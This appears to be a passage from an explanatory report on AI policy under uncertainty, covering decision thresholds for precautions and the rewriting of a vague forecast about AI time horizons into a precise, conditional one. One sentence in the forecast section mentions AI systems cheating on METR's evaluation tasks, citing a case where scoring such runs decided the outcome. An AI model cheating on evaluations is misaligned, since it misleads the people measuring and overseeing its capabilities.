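*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, because some harms are hard to document before they happen and companies hold much of the relevant data. It points out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. It recommends starting with rules that make risks easier to study, and lists 15 such regulatory goals.

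The two groups are closer than their titles suggest, since both want governments to require or encourage the production of evidence. Bommasani and Casper were also both in the writing group for the 2026 safety report. The two groups still disagree about what to do about a serious but unproven risk while that evidence is being produced.

Suppose a precaution costs €10 million and would prevent a loss of €200 million. If the choice is now or never, the precaution is worth its cost when the chance of the loss is above 5% (10 ÷ 200). On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers 0% to 10%, so an official who receives only those words can't tell whether the precaution is worth its cost.

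Now suppose the loss, if it comes, is equally likely to come this year or next, and that research will show by the end of this year whether it is still on its way. The official can wait and pay for the precaution only if it is needed. With p as the chance of the loss:

expected cost of waiting = (p ÷ 2) × €200 million + (p ÷ 2) × €10 million = p × €105 million

Acting now is better than waiting only if p is above about 9.5%. The chance to learn nearly doubles the threshold from 5%. But if the research takes two years, the answer comes too late to help and the threshold is 5% again.

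The dispute therefore depends largely on whether evidence will arrive before the harm, and on how easily a government can withdraw a rule that proves useless. Both vary by risk. Evidence on jobs accumulates in monthly statistics, and a retraining scheme is easy to end. Evidence on whether AI can help someone start a pandemic may not become conclusive until someone has used it to start one, so it would be strange to demand the same standard of proof for both risks.

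### Rewriting a forecast

The sentence "AI will do month-long projects by 2027" is easy to remember and nearly impossible to check. "By 2027" could mean before the year starts or before it ends. "Do" could mean once, half the time or always, and "projects" could include organising a conference. "Will" also leaves no room for doubt. A better version might be:

> A company will more likely than not (about 65%) have released an AI system with a 50% time horizon of at least 167 working hours on METR's software tasks by 31 December 2027. This assumes that companies keep expanding their computing power and that no pause in training or releasing leading models lasts more than six months. Runs in which the system cheats count as failures. The 80% range for the date of the first such release is March 2027 to the end of 2029. Confidence in these figures is low because the estimate of the recent growth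 rate rests on few models and on long tasks that METR has seldom timed people doing. If no system released by 31 March 2027 has a time horizon of 60 hours or more, the probability falls to about 40%.

The target is METR's time horizon because it has a published method and a record going back to 2019. Giving the figure as 167 hours, a month of working time, avoids confusion with a calendar month. Counting cheating as failure matters because the scoring of such runs can decide whether a system reaches the target, as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding should also cover the case where METR stops publishing. One solution is to accept an estimate that any group publishes by the end of June 2028 using METR's method, and to void the question if there isn't one.

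The target is narrower than it seemed in the original sentence. It doesn't cover projects that people have to judge, or work that depends on knowing an organisation well. A forecaster who wants to make a claim about those needs a separate finding with a lower probability.

The condition names events that would break the trend without showing that the forecaster had misread it. The middle projection, June 2027, is about six months before the deadline, so a pause shorter than that would often not change the answer. A reader who wants an unconditional forecast can adjust for the chance that the condition fails. If the condition has a 90% chance of holding, and the target would be missed if it failed, the overall probability is just under 60%.

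The 65% comes from the earlier projections from Claude Opus 4.6, which start at either METR's main estimate of 12 hours or the lowest alternative, 5.3 hours. The weights and chances are judgements.

| Doubling time | Date from 12 hours | Date from 5.3 hours | Weight | Chance by end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | April 2027 | 30% | 95% |
| 131 days | June 2027 | November 2027 | 40% | 75% |
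| 196 days | February 2028 | October 2028 | 30% | 20% |

Multiplying each weight by its chance and adding the results gives 64.5%. Moving 20 points of weight from the fastest row to the slowest lowers the total to about 50%, and the reverse raises it to about 80%. "About 65%" is therefore a fair description, since "64.5%" would suggest precision that the weights don't have. Before publishing the finding, the forecaster should replace the starting values with METR's November 2026 measurements.

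The date range is wider than the span of dates in the table. Its early end excludes about a third of the fastest branch, which is 10% of the total. Its late end excludes the same share of the slowest branch, to allow for the trend breaking down altogether.

A probability of 65% is "likely" on both intelligence scales but falls just below the IPCC's 66% threshold for that word. "More likely than not" is true on any scale, and the number beside it conveys most of the information. If the audience might notice only the chance of success, the forecaster can add that there is about a 35% chance of missing the target.

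Giving this probability departs from strict IPCC practice, under which an event's likelihood should come with high or very high confidence. The evidence here supports no more than low confidence, the same as its GRADE rating for the recent pace of growth. But a ministry that has to set next year's budget will use some number, and 65% with a clear warning is better than one it makes up. The warning has its own sentence, as ICD 203 requires, so that readers don't lower the 65% to account for it.

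The sign that would change the forecast has to come early enough to be useful. By the end of March 2027, a starting value of 12 hours would grow to about 310 hours on the fastest trend, 110 on the middle one and 53 on the slowest. Suppose the chance of seeing nothing at or above 60 hours by then is 5%, 30% and 80% on the three trends. If nothing that high appears, multiplying these chances by the original weights and rescaling gives new weights of 4%, 32% and 64%, which lower the forecast to about 40%. The forecast should fall somewhat further, because the same evidence would also reduce the chances within each row.

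The full version is too long for a headline, so someone will shorten it. The forecaster can write a short version first that keeps the most important parts: "If current investment continues, there is about a 65% chance that by the end of 2027 an AI system will succeed at half of software tasks that take people a month, but the evidence is weak."
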